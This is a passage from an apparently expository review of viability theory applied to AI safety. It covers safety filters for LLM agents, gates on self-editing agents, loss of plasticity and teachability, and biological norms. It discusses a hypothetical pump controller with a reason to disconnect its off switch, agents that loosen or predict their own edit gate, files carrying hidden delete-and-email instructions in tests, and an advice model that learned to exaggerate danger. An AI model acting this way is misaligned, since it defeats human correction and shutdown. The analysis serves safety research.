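ReGuard performed nearly as well as the controller with the true state, so the text evidently contained most of the information needed to drive. The comparison with the larger models is less informative because ReGuard had trained on this task for 66 hours, while the larger models had only instructions. Newer models or longer reasoning might also do much better.

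Most of ReGuard's errors were dangerous, because it predicted that its recovery policy would save the car when it would not. It correctly identified 99 per cent of the actions after which the recovery policy would succeed, but only 56 per cent of those after which the policy would fail.

The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models and compared it with a flag-and-block guardrail, a version of the safety classifier LlamaGuard that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. The simulation stopped whenever LlamaGuard raised a flag, so it had the lowest failure rate, but its cars reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. Success is the fairer measure here because a real car cannot avoid a collision by ending the simulation.

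They also gave LlamaGuard a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove alone. The combination did not do substantially better, because LlamaGuard looked only one step ahead and often handed over control when the car could no longer be saved. A viability calculation identifies the right moment to hand over control, so this result is the paper's best evidence for the approach.

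The shopping test had no flag-and-block baseline and used only eight carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven, as did GPT-4o without special training, and ReGuard's base model succeeded with five. The two-cart difference between ReGuard and its base model is too small to show much.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise chose a different action. ReGuard intervened when it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe, which happened in 62.1 per cent of steps for the first driver and 72.4 per cent for the second. Compared with receiving no advice, success rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent for the first driver and from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent for the second. This test had no flag-and-block baseline either.

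The advice-writing model also received the correct steering action in its prompt, so the test mainly measured persuasion. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instruction in capitals for the driver who wanted urgency. The failure set included only crashing and leaving the road, so it did not discourage exaggeration or pressure.

Pandya and colleagues chose driving because they could compute a near-ideal filter for comparison, and they do not propose that language models should drive cars. They offer no formal guarantee, but point out that flag-and-block guardrails have none either, and that statistical methods could add one after training. The comparison with those guardrails is fair, but ReGuard is still a learned approximation whose errors nobody has bounded.

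### Steering text as the model writes it

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to the text itself. Its method, BRT-Align, uses the activations in the model's twentieth layer for the latest token as the state. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always outputs the most likely next token, which makes its future deterministic. The state is still incomplete, because each new token also depends on stored information about all the earlier ones.

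The failure set comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets to recognise offensive language. If c is the probability it gives that the text so far is offensive, the margin is

ℓ = 0.5 − c.

A second network learns to predict the lowest margin still to come in a completion, working backwards from the ends of recorded completions. BRT stands for backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time, whatever controls are applied. In viability terms, the tube contains the failed states and the states doomed to fail within that time.

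BRT-Align computes the states from which the model will produce offensive text if nobody intervenes. By that standard, any vehicle rolling towards a wall would count as certain to crash, even if the driver could still brake. The prediction is useful as a warning, but it does not show whether intervening could prevent the offensive text.

When the predicted margin falls to a chosen threshold, the method tries random changes to the internal state, up to a maximum size, and applies the one with the best predicted margin. This change need not be the smallest that would improve the margin, although Karnik and Bansal describe it as minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B, the maximum size was 100, which is greater than the length of the longest internal state they measured, 80.

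For the five models tested, the table gives the share of offensive completions that became inoffensive with the reinforcement-learning version of BRT-Align and with the better of two earlier control-based methods. The last column covers all completions, including those that were already harmless.

| Model | BRT-Align | Better earlier method | All inoffensive completions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
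| Qwen2-1.5B (2024) | 84.8% | 33.4% | 92.0% to 96.8% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 73.1% | 48.4% | 90.1% to 95.9% |
| Ministral 8B (2024) | 69.4% | 38.0% | 92.5% to 96.6% |
| Falcon 7B (2023) | 54.0% | 29.9% | 96.1% to 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 67.4% | 40.4% | 98.1% to 98.3% |

These rescues show that most of the offensive completions were avoidable, but the overall gains are smaller than the rescue rates suggest. For Qwen2, rescuing 84.8 per cent of the 8 per cent of completions that were offensive should have raised the inoffensive share to about 98.8 per cent. Steering may have made some harmless text offensive, although the overall figures come from one training run and the rescue rates from five.

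On Llama 2, the monitor caught 98.5 per cent of offensive completions but flagged 25 per cent of inoffensive ones. If one completion in ten is offensive, the monitor will raise about 98 correct flags and 225 false ones per thousand completions.

The larger problem is that the same learned classifier defined failure, supplied the training signal and graded the results, so the experiment shows only that steering satisfies the classifier. In one example, Llama 2 began to describe sexual violence, while the steered version produced a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but meaningless. Calm, polite instructions for making a weapon might also pass the classifier. If the classifier misses a kind of harm, the calculation will also treat the states leading to it as safe.

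Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that offensiveness is only one kind of harm, but say their method can use any classifier. They also suggest smoother filters to preserve coherence and call for tests against adversaries who adapt.

### Estimating the time left

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose the Agent Viability Framework for agents that stay within their permissions but drift into harmful behaviour over many operations. The state consists mainly of statistics: how far recent tool use and transactions have moved from a reference pattern, how unequally the system treats groups of customers, and how stable its own learned thresholds are. It allows an action x only if

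S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε.

S is the estimated capacity to act correctly, and ε is a safety margin. The other terms estimate risks that a single action may not reveal: behavioural drift, bias, and harmful sequences of individually acceptable actions. Marín and Chaudhary call this a design principle and do not claim that these are the only risks.

The time to the boundary is estimated from a weighted average of the distances to three limits, with weights of 0.5 for drift, 0.3 for bias and 0.2 for stability. A straight line is fitted to recent values of this average and extended to find when it will reach zero.

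The paper's example of a lending agent shows the weakness of averaging. After 300 applications, the distances are 0.960, 0.376 and 0.833, which gives an index of 0.760. Only the second distance, for bias, is shrinking, because the agent blocks a growing share of minority applicants. The index falls by 0.000624 per application, so the estimated time left is 1,219 applications, but the agent will reach the bias limit in about 181. Ashby's essential variables cannot compensate for one another, whereas in this average, good scores on drift and stability hide an approaching failure on bias.

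The estimate overstates the time left, so Marín and Chaudhary are wrong to call it conservative. They acknowledge the problem but reply that the framework also monitors each limit separately and that, in this example, a direct check on disparity triggers the intervention. They add that a separate forecast for each limit would fix the estimate.

In a second example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account to stay below a $5,000 approval threshold. The index stays near 0.913 throughout. A separate rule about sequences blocks the fifth transfer, although the rule's stated conditions are already met at the third.

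Marín and Chaudhary also prove that their version of the viability kernel is never empty. The proof works because the controller can always stop the agent, and a stopped agent counts as viable. LlamaGuard's simulated cars avoided crashes in much the same way. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem deliberately weak. To keep the agent within the limits without stopping it, the controller would have to tighten its thresholds fast enough to counter the drift. They assume it can do this but have not tested it.

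Both examples use assumed numbers, so they can show that the equations fit together, but not how many real failures the system would catch or how many harmless actions it would block. Marín and Chaudhary also compare the framework with eleven documented agent failures. In their own judgement, its coverage is high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They leave measured tests to later work.

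### Where the mathematics carries over

The mathematics carries over best when engineers can describe the task with a few facts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether it has received confirmation. Engineers also list the irreversible harms and the possible results of each action. They then use logs of earlier runs to estimate how likely each result is, with margins of error.

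Let V₀ be 1 in harmful states and 0 elsewhere. For every other state except the safe stop, where V remains 0, the method works backwards:

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over probabilities consistent with the logs, of E[Vₖ₋₁(s′)].

After T rounds, the calculation gives an upper limit on the probability of harm within T steps. The method keeps forbidding actions until this limit is no higher than a chosen threshold. The limit holds whichever permitted actions the agent chooses, so engineers can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

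Baheri and Wei tested one such filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models (2024), each at two randomness settings. In some episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to delete records and email them out. Without the filter, the seven controllers' rates of harm ranged from 0 to 84.7 per cent of episodes. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes. The logs contained no examples of the harmful sequences, but the filter treated unfamiliar actions as uncertain and blocked them where they could lead to harm.

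This is much stronger support than the other proposals have, but it only bounds a probability over a limited task, with a small chance that the logs were misleading. The bound also depends on the chosen facts describing the state completely enough. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test found a problem in four of the seven cases it could check, but passing such a test does not prove that a state is complete. The method also assumes that handing control to a human is always safe, which is reasonable for many file operations but false for a moving car.

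Engineers have good models of how cars move, so *SanDRA* (2025) can use reachability analysis to check a language model's driving decisions before the vehicle carries them out. No comparable model exists for the websites and people that a general agent deals with, so some guardrails use a language model to predict what will happen.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with Qwen3.5-27B, Gemini-3.7-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra. Blocking actions based on predictions improved adherence to safety rules in digital workflows for all four. In simulated household tasks, the rate of confirmed safe success rose from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini but fell for the other three. The workflows used about 6.3 times as many tokens. Predictions became less reliable further ahead. Some safety gains persisted even when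 the researchers corrupted the predictions, so those gains did not depend on accurate predictions. They did not test ReGuard, which learns from simulated outcomes instead of written forecasts. But ReGuard needs a simulator that gets those outcomes right, and Pandya and colleagues accept that this is an open problem for many kinds of agent.

A fixed specification also causes problems when the user's constraints change. If a shopper raises the budget from $50 to $80, a filter trained for the old budget may keep removing items that the new one allows. Pandya and colleagues leave it to future work to build filters that accept new specifications during use, and suggest that written rules, constitutions or formulas in temporal logic could supply these specifications. The filter would also need a way to check that a change comes from someone entitled to make it, since a message announcing a higher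 budget could come from the shopper or from text hidden in a web page. Marín and Chaudhary's automatic controller can only tighten its limits, and a human has to correct it when it becomes too strict. This makes it harder for an attacker to loosen the limits, but legitimate changes have to wait for a person.

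## Agents that change how they learn

The learners described so far update their policies, models and estimates of what is safe by a method that a designer has fixed. Some recent agents can also change that method. A coding agent may give itself a new kind of memory, add a step that tests its programs, or alter its rule for deciding which changes to keep. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the part of the agent that proposes changes and the part that does the tasks belong to the same editable program, so the agent can rewrite both.

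An agent that edits how it learns can perform well afterward and still have lost the ability to learn something it will need later. A safety filter on its actions does not prevent this, because the damage is to its learning process and may not affect its actions right away. We therefore also need to know which learning processes the agent must never adopt.

### Treating the learner as a state

Viability theory can frame the problem if we treat the learner itself as the state, which consists of the predictors it can represent, its update rule and its criteria for accepting edits. An edit is then an action that turns one learner into another. Let K be the set of learners that can still learn from new evidence and correction. The viability kernel is the set of learners in K from which some sequence of edits keeps the agent in K forever.

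None of the papers in this section uses viability theory, so reading their conditions as a kernel over learners is an interpretation, and it fits only loosely. The conditions mostly require that the agent can still learn after any permitted sequence of edits, which makes them closer to an invariance kernel. In this reading, a rule that permits only certain edits corresponds to the regulation map.

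### Why capacity has to stay bounded

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent can edit itself and still be guaranteed to learn. Their agent sees correctly labelled examples and chooses a predictor, a function that guesses the label of a new example, from a family of predictors. A predictor's error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the agent's error will very probably be close to the lowest in the family. The number of examples needed must not depend on how the examples are distributed, because the agent does not know the distribution in advance.

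Such a guarantee is possible only if the family has limited capacity. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which each input is a number between −1 and 1, each label is plus or minus, and the predictor takes the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d. With d = 1, the polynomial is a straight line, which changes sign at most once. Such lines can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus, so the VC dimension is 2. In general, a polynomial of degree at most d changes sign at most d times, and the family's VC dimension is d + 1.

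When capacity is too high, a good fit to the examples is little evidence that the agent will predict new ones well. Suppose it has 100 examples and can use polynomials up to degree 199, which can fit any labels on 200 points. Even if coin tosses decided those labels, some polynomial would fit them all. But the agent has seen at most 100 of the points and can only guess the others, so on average it will get at least a quarter of the 200 wrong. More examples solve the problem if the degree is fixed, but if the degree can rise without limit, there is always a larger set of points on which the agent does just as badly, however many examples it has.

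Now let the agent raise the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the evidence it has. A higher degree never worsens the best fit to existing examples and often improves it, so each edit may look sensible. To see whether the guarantee survives, collect every predictor in every family that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting edits. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives if and only if this combined family G_reach satisfies

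VC(G_reach) ≤ K for some finite K.

(K is a number here, not the constraint set.) Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough. Suppose each edit leaves the agent with one fixed polynomial. Each family then has a VC dimension of zero, but all the polynomials together have an infinite one, and an agent that uses its data to choose among them can overfit just as badly as before. Switching to a different training algorithm leaves the family unchanged. Edits to architecture, tools or memory matter to the theorem through the predictors they make available.

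The theorem applies a classical result to a new set of predictors, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It establishes when learning can be guaranteed, but large neural networks often learn well where worst-case bounds give no guarantee. Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will keep raising their capacity past every limit, but the proof assumes that the agent's utility directly rewards capacity. Other agents without a cap might cross the boundary, but the proof does not show that they will.

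### Two gates for every edit

To keep an agent inside this boundary, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The designer first chooses a family G whose capacity is at most K, a limit that depends on how many training examples there are. The designer must do this before looking at the validation data, which are labelled examples that the agent has not trained on. The agent may then adopt an edit only if

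new family ⊆ G, and

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ).

Here ε is a margin that, with high probability, covers the difference between validation error and true error for every predictor in G. The constant τ is the minimum reduction in true error that the designer requires. Suppose ε = 0.01, τ = 0.02 and the current validation error is 0.30. The new predictor must then have a validation error of 0.26 or less. If the margin holds, the old predictor's true error is at least 0.29 and the new one's is at most 0.27, so the edit lowers true error by at least 0.02.

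Because ε covers all of G at once, the agent can test any number of edits on the same validation data. But if anyone adjusts G or the thresholds after seeing the results, the agent needs fresh data or a more careful way of reusing the old data.

A higher cap requires more validation data. The margin ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples, so four times the capacity requires four times as many examples to keep ε the same.

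The rule also limits how often the agent can change. Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, so

number of accepted edits ≤ (initial error − lowest possible error in G) / τ.

If the error starts at 0.30 and can fall to 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the agent can adopt at most ten edits in total. A smaller τ would permit more, but with ε = 0.01 the validation error has to fall by 0.02 for each edit even if τ is zero. The gate also rejects edits that make the agent easier to correct but leave its accuracy unchanged, though a safety engineer might want these edits most.

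### Testing edits to working agents

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that edit the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They also call their rule Two-Gate, but it has no capacity cap. An edit must improve performance on tasks that the agent has been failing, without changing performance too much on tasks that it has been completing. Let Z be the agent's failure rate, L the part of the change in overall expected reward that comes from failed tasks, and δ the largest average change allowed on the other tasks. The overall gain is then at least

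L − (1 − Z)δ.

If an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks and δ = 0.05, the gain is certain to be positive only if L exceeds 0.03. In practice the rule also subtracts allowances for estimation error.

As an agent improves, it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose. If every task is either passed or failed, δ is 0.05 and measurement is perfect, an agent that succeeds on more than about 95 per cent of its tasks can never pass the gate again. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that counts only the losses an edit is measured to cause, which can approve improvements above that level. But smaller gains take more testing to prove. If u is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the maximum, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u.

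In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the gate accepted 2 of 288 proposed edits. On separate tasks, 26 to 39 per cent of the proposals from each of three generation methods appeared to meet the target. Further runs confirmed that one rejected edit did improve performance on those tasks. The gate had rejected it because 48 validation tasks were too few to establish the required gain. A cautious gate can therefore reject many good edits, and an agent may seem to have stopped improving only because there is too little test data.

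Cai and colleagues also prove that an edit can pass every test and still be the last one that helps. They construct two agents that face four tasks. Each solves one task at first, and the same edit lets each solve a second. One agent's next edit lets it solve a third task, while the other's later edits change nothing. The evidence available when the first edit is made is identical for both agents, so no test of that edit could tell them apart. After the first edit, the agent that stops improving is in something like a doomed state, although it has lost only the chance to improve.

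Both two-gate guarantees are simplest when the tasks come from a fixed distribution, and this is a serious limitation. People usually correct an agent because something has changed, such as the law or a user's wishes. Cai and colleagues can allow for gradual change. If Δₖ is the guaranteed gain from each accepted edit and ηₖ measures how much the mix of tasks shifts between steps, the total gain is at least

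ΣΔₖ − Σηₖ.

Ten edits that each gain at least 0.02 add up to at least 0.20. If up to 3 per cent of the mix changes at each step, the formula subtracts 0.30, and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. The agent also needs fresh reference data after every accepted edit.

### Losing the ability to learn

Wang and colleagues' capacity gate caps the capacity of the agent's family of predictors but sets no minimum. An edit can pass both gates while shrinking the family, because the theorem compares the final predictor only with the best one in the final family, however small.

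Another of their examples shows that an agent can lose its learning guarantee this way even if its capacity never rises. A threshold predictor labels a whole number 1 if it is at least k and 0 otherwise. The family of all such predictors has a VC dimension of only 1, and an ordinary computer can learn it. But if the agent cuts its memory down to N possible states, it can finish training in at most N different ways, so it cannot tell more than N thresholds apart.

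Neural networks can also lose the ability to learn without any such edit. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in succession. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Networks labelled up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse, although the tasks had not become harder. This differs from forgetting, because the networks were failing to learn new tasks.

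Dohare and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated ant-like robot. Its walking improved for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, even though its environment hadn't changed. So an agent that refuses every edit can still leave K through ordinary training.

Language models can also lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each full rotation, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower at learning it, though the changes were small and the larger models improved at first. According to the researchers' fitted formula, doubling a model's size delays the decline by about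 77 per cent. The three smallest models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate that a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks lost much less plasticity when tasks changed gradually. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss with continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. A penalty on large weights also helped in many cases.

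### The case for teachability

A year after their theorem, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent that edits itself must behave acceptably now and also remain teachable. An agent is teachable, in their sense, if it can still take in and act on new human information, such as corrections, revised constraints and different goals, after any sequence of permitted edits.

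Changes to several parts of an agent's design could make it less teachable. If it discards every concept that does not help with its task, it may lose the concept of consent and then treat each correction about consent as an isolated exception. It may keep learning from reward while its update rule gives less and less weight to correction. Its criteria for accepting edits may come to exclude any that would make it easier to redirect. All of this could happen without the agent being hostile towards people, and it could still pass its usual behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues add that an agent may have a reason to change in these ways if correction tends to reduce its reward.

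Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on a synthetic classification task. One learner stopped training when its step sizes added up to 2.40, while another continued to 5.76. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. Both then received the same limited corrective training, and the researchers measured how much this helped on correction data that neither learner had seen. The gain was 0.0050 for the learner that stopped early and 0.0044 for the other, or 11.8 per cent less.

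This study is very weak evidence. The gains have error ranges of ±0.0039 and ±0.0033, several times larger than the difference between them, and the correction barely helped either learner. Neither learner edited itself; they differed only in how long they trained. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy and do not claim that it validates their position. It is mainly useful as a model for an audit in which auditors give the agent a fixed set of corrections after each edit and measure how far its behaviour moves on cases outside that set. The studies of plasticity loss are much stronger evidence that a network can become worse at learning while it trains, although they did not test human correction.

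### What it costs to stay teachable

Wang and colleagues propose that the gate reject any edit that takes the agent's response to correction below a set floor. They also propose giving the agent a plasticity reserve, for example an extra module that corrective training can change but ordinary optimisation cannot. They accept that the reserve may reduce performance, and compare it to braking distance. The comparison suits the vehicle at the wall, which gives up speed so that it can still stop. But the driver can use v²/(2b) to calculate exactly how much distance to keep, and nobody has a comparable formula for the size of a plasticity reserve.

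A floor on plasticity is compatible in principle with a cap on capacity, even though small networks lose plasticity sooner. The cap applies to everything the agent can reach, so it can be set high enough to include the reserve, and continual backpropagation preserves plasticity without enlarging the network. In practice, the two conflict when validation data is limited, because a larger family needs more examples to keep ε small. A designer with few examples may have to choose between a network that stays plastic for longer and a gate that can detect modest improvements.

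More plasticity is not always better. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its actions. They prove that this equals the environment's empowerment, meaning its power to influence the agent, and that plasticity can limit the agent's own influence on the environment. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in any web page would be highly plastic by this definition. Teachability is narrower because it concerns useful correction.

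Among current agents, the best performer is not always the one that improves most for a given cost. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had agents with frozen model weights play repeated rounds of games. Between rounds, each agent could revise the tools, strategies and notes that its later instances would inherit. The paper defined plasticity as the gain in score on unseen games per unit of learning cost. Across chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000. Claude Fable 5 gained only 57 but reached the highest level of play. The ranking depended on the task and on providers' prices. In the dungeon game NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from about 570 to 420.

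These figures measure how efficiently agents get better at winning, but an agent could learn chess quickly and still ignore a person's correction. A run with GPT-5.5 is more relevant to teachability. The agent's notes repeatedly included an instruction to load its saved move-picking program immediately, but the agent kept using its first steps to list and read files. An agent can therefore record a correction without acting on it, so counting accepted updates is a poor test of whether correction works.

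### Protecting the gate

A safety filter can make even a hostile learner safe, as long as the learner cannot alter the filter. The same is true of a gate on edits. If the gate is part of the program the agent can rewrite, a single edit could both improve the predictor and loosen the gate, and the validation data would show only the improvement.

Wang and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on what they call gate integrity. The designer can make the gate unchangeable, have a separate system enforce it, or allow only changes to it that keep the reachable family within its cap. The last option requires something to check the changes, and that checker needs protection too. Wang and colleagues say they have not solved this regress.

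An agent may be able to predict a gate's decisions even if it cannot alter the gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a limit on such gates. Suppose the edited agent can run a copy of the gate on its own code, and performs worse than before if the gate accepts it but better if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always reaches a decision by a fixed procedure will then be wrong about this edit, either accepting a change that is not an improvement or rejecting one that is.

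The theorem does limited damage to safety because the designer can choose which kind of mistake to risk. For example, a gate can reject every edit it cannot verify, though it will then miss some improvements. The theorem behind Wang and colleagues' gates avoids the problem because its predictors only label examples, and their errors do not depend on the gate's verdict. The errors of agents that run code and use tools may depend on it.

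Keeping the test outside the agent's reach is the most practical protection so far. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses an evaluator that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. The evaluator only scores the system, and the improvement procedure selects which changes to keep using its own evidence. The scores can show that a change was harmful, but someone has to act on them.

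A gate that nobody could change would also preserve its designer's mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if an agent can revise its own tests, a higher score may mean only that the tests have become easier. It suggests freezing a set of candidate agents and scoring them with the old test, the new test and a protected reference. Reviewers can then see which decisions the new test would change and whether independent outcomes support those changes. This lets people update the gate without giving the agent control of it, as long as the agent cannot alter the reference.

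## Whose survival, and who sets the bounds

Viability theory takes a constraint set K as given and describes how a system can stay inside it, but it does not determine what K should contain. The choice is easy for a vehicle near a wall, because nobody wants a crash. But many systems affect several parties, and a limit that protects one can harm another.

If a controller pumps water from a river into a town's tank, some limits would protect the controller itself, which needs electricity and a working computer. Others would protect the townspeople, who need water in the tank, or the river, where fish need a minimum flow.

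### A reason to disable the switch

Suppose the designer wants a reliable water supply and so requires the controller to run at all times. An engineer can stop it at any moment by pressing a switch, which counts as a disturbance in the model. The controller can either keep pumping or disconnect the switch before anyone can press it. If it keeps pumping, the engineer may press the switch and take the system out of K. Disconnecting the switch is therefore the only viable action, and a safety filter would impose it even if the controller had proposed to keep pumping.

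The controller is under pressure to disconnect its off switch if its own operation is an essential variable, in Ashby's sense, and the engineer can end that operation. It doesn't need to fear death. Leaving the engineer out of the model would remove this pressure, but the filter would then let the controller disconnect the switch for any other reason. A better design counts the stopped state as acceptable and requires the switch to stay connected.

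Limits that protect people can also lead the controller to disconnect its off switch. The tank holds 480 cubic metres and the town uses 40 an hour, so a full tank lasts 12 hours. Suppose K requires water in the tank, nobody else can run the pumps, and the engineer may leave the controller off for days. Every press of the switch then leads to a doomed state, because the tank could empty before the controller is turned back on. If K also requires a connected switch, no state is viable. If it doesn't, disconnecting the switch is again the only viable action, this time to keep the town supplied with water.

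The remedy is a pump that people can run by hand, so that the stopped state is viable. Under Marín and Chaudhary's framework, every stopped agent counts as viable, but that is reasonable only if someone or something else can take over its essential work.

### Whether survival creates norms

Nobody chose the limits within which a bacterium survives, and some philosophers and biologists conclude that living things establish their own norms by keeping themselves alive. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, contrast this with the norms for artefacts such as pumps, which come from designers and users. The same machine can be broken for one purpose and good for another. A bacterium can fail to swim towards sugar regardless of what anyone wants from it, whereas it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

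A single boundary between life and death leaves no room for doing badly and then recovering. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity adds direction. Near the boundary, an adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that carry it towards the edge from those that carry it away, and acts to reverse or weaken the dangerous ones. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to measure how much correction a system needs, so they simulated a very simple cell. It has a concentration A of catalyst, which turns food into more catalyst and also decays. If F is the concentration of food, A changes at the rate

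A′ = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A.

With F = 1.4, the catalyst settles at about 7.57 if it starts above 1.76, and disappears if it starts below that. When F is less than about 1.1, the cell dies no matter how much catalyst it starts with.

Barandiaran and Egbert call a state viable if the cell will survive with its food supply unchanged, precarious if it will die unless conditions change, and terminal if no possible change can save it. The viability kernel would contain the viable states and the precarious ones from which the cell can recover.

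For each precarious state, they define a "normative field", the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell. Its size depends on how close the cell is to death. If food could rise instantly from 1.4, a cell with 1.5 units of catalyst would recover at a level just above 1.56, but a cell with 1 unit would need more than 2.15. Behaviour follows the cell's norms if its effects correlate positively with this field, as swimming towards food does. In a paper on biological malfunction, Barandiaran uses the field to distinguish between traits that help too slowly, traits that do not help and traits that have no effect. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still defends the broader view that purposive systems, from protocells to humans, require concepts such as norms and reasons.

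The simulation shows how to measure a threat to survival, but it doesn't settle whether the result is a norm. García-Valdecasas (2021) objects in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a substance helps to produce more of itself, already have the features that are supposed to explain purpose in organisms. The simulated cell is a single autocatalytic reaction, and Barandiaran and Egbert accept that it may be too simple to count as an individual.

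Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2013), in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, argue that a norm requires a difference between being right and merely seeming right to oneself. They use Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, then answers 1004 when the teacher asks for 1000 + 2. The pupil insists that the rule was to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. If he were the only judge, any answer could fit some version of the rule, so someone else must be able to correct him. Nobody corrects a cell, so on this view a cell that swims away from food and dies has failed to survive but has done nothing incorrect.

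Requiring a community of correctors seems too strict for biology, where we can reasonably say that a heart is working badly. But even if survival does create norms for an organism, those norms concern only what is good for that organism. A tumour that grows its own blood supply is keeping itself alive, but that is no reason for a surgeon to leave it in place. Likewise, a controller that disconnects its switch may be following the norms of its own persistence. This is no objection to Barandiaran and Egbert's model, since they leave ethical norms outside the scope of their paper, but it is a good reason not to base a machine's limits on what keeps it running.

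### The kernel as a mark of agenthood

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses the viability kernel to help decide what counts as an agent. He separates agenthood, which requires something stable enough to have actions, from agency, which requires those actions to make a difference to the world. In his finite simulations, each action uses resources, and the system can take only actions it has enough resources for. He then computes the robust kernel. If the kernel is empty, no policy can keep the candidate in existence, so the candidate lacks agenthood.

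Besides having a non-empty kernel, the candidate must behave like a stable object when an observer ignores its small details, and it must have a choice of actions that lead to different outcomes outside it. Tsiokos measures the latter as empowerment, the most information that a choice of actions can transmit to a later outcome. A system with only one action has zero empowerment. A system driven by a fixed external schedule also has zero in the correct model, but appears to have one bit if the modeller mistakes the schedule for a choice.

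The result depends heavily on which states the modeller calls safe. A pebble has a non-empty kernel if it only has to remain intact, though it would fail the empowerment test. A human being has an empty kernel if the safe set requires living forever. Tsiokos says that these measures are proxies and establish nothing about goals, consciousness or real organisms. The kernel may help identify what can persist as an agent, but it does not show that the agent ought to persist.

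### Rewarding a return to balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns an organism's needs into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each internal variable hᵢ, such as temperature or glucose, an ideal value hᵢ*, called its setpoint. The animal's drive is its overall distance from these values:

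D(H) = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

H is the list of internal variables, and n and m control how steeply drive grows with each deviation. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r(t) = D(H(t)) − D(H(t+1)).

If food is the only variable, n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the deviation. An animal that is 4 units short earns 7 points by eating one unit of food, since its drive falls from 16 to 9, but an animal that is 2 units short earns only 3. An animal that is 1 unit short and eats 3 units overshoots by 2, so its drive rises from 1 to 4 and it loses 3 points.

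Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising deviations over time, provided that the animal discounts the future. In discrete time, if γ is the discount factor and drive stays bounded, the total discounted reward is

D(H(0)) − (1 − γ)[D(H(1)) + γD(H(2)) + γ²D(H(3)) + …].

The starting drive is fixed, so the animal can raise its total only by lowering later drive. Without discounting, the rewards along a finite path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an animal that nearly starves and then recovers would score the same as one that stays well fed throughout.

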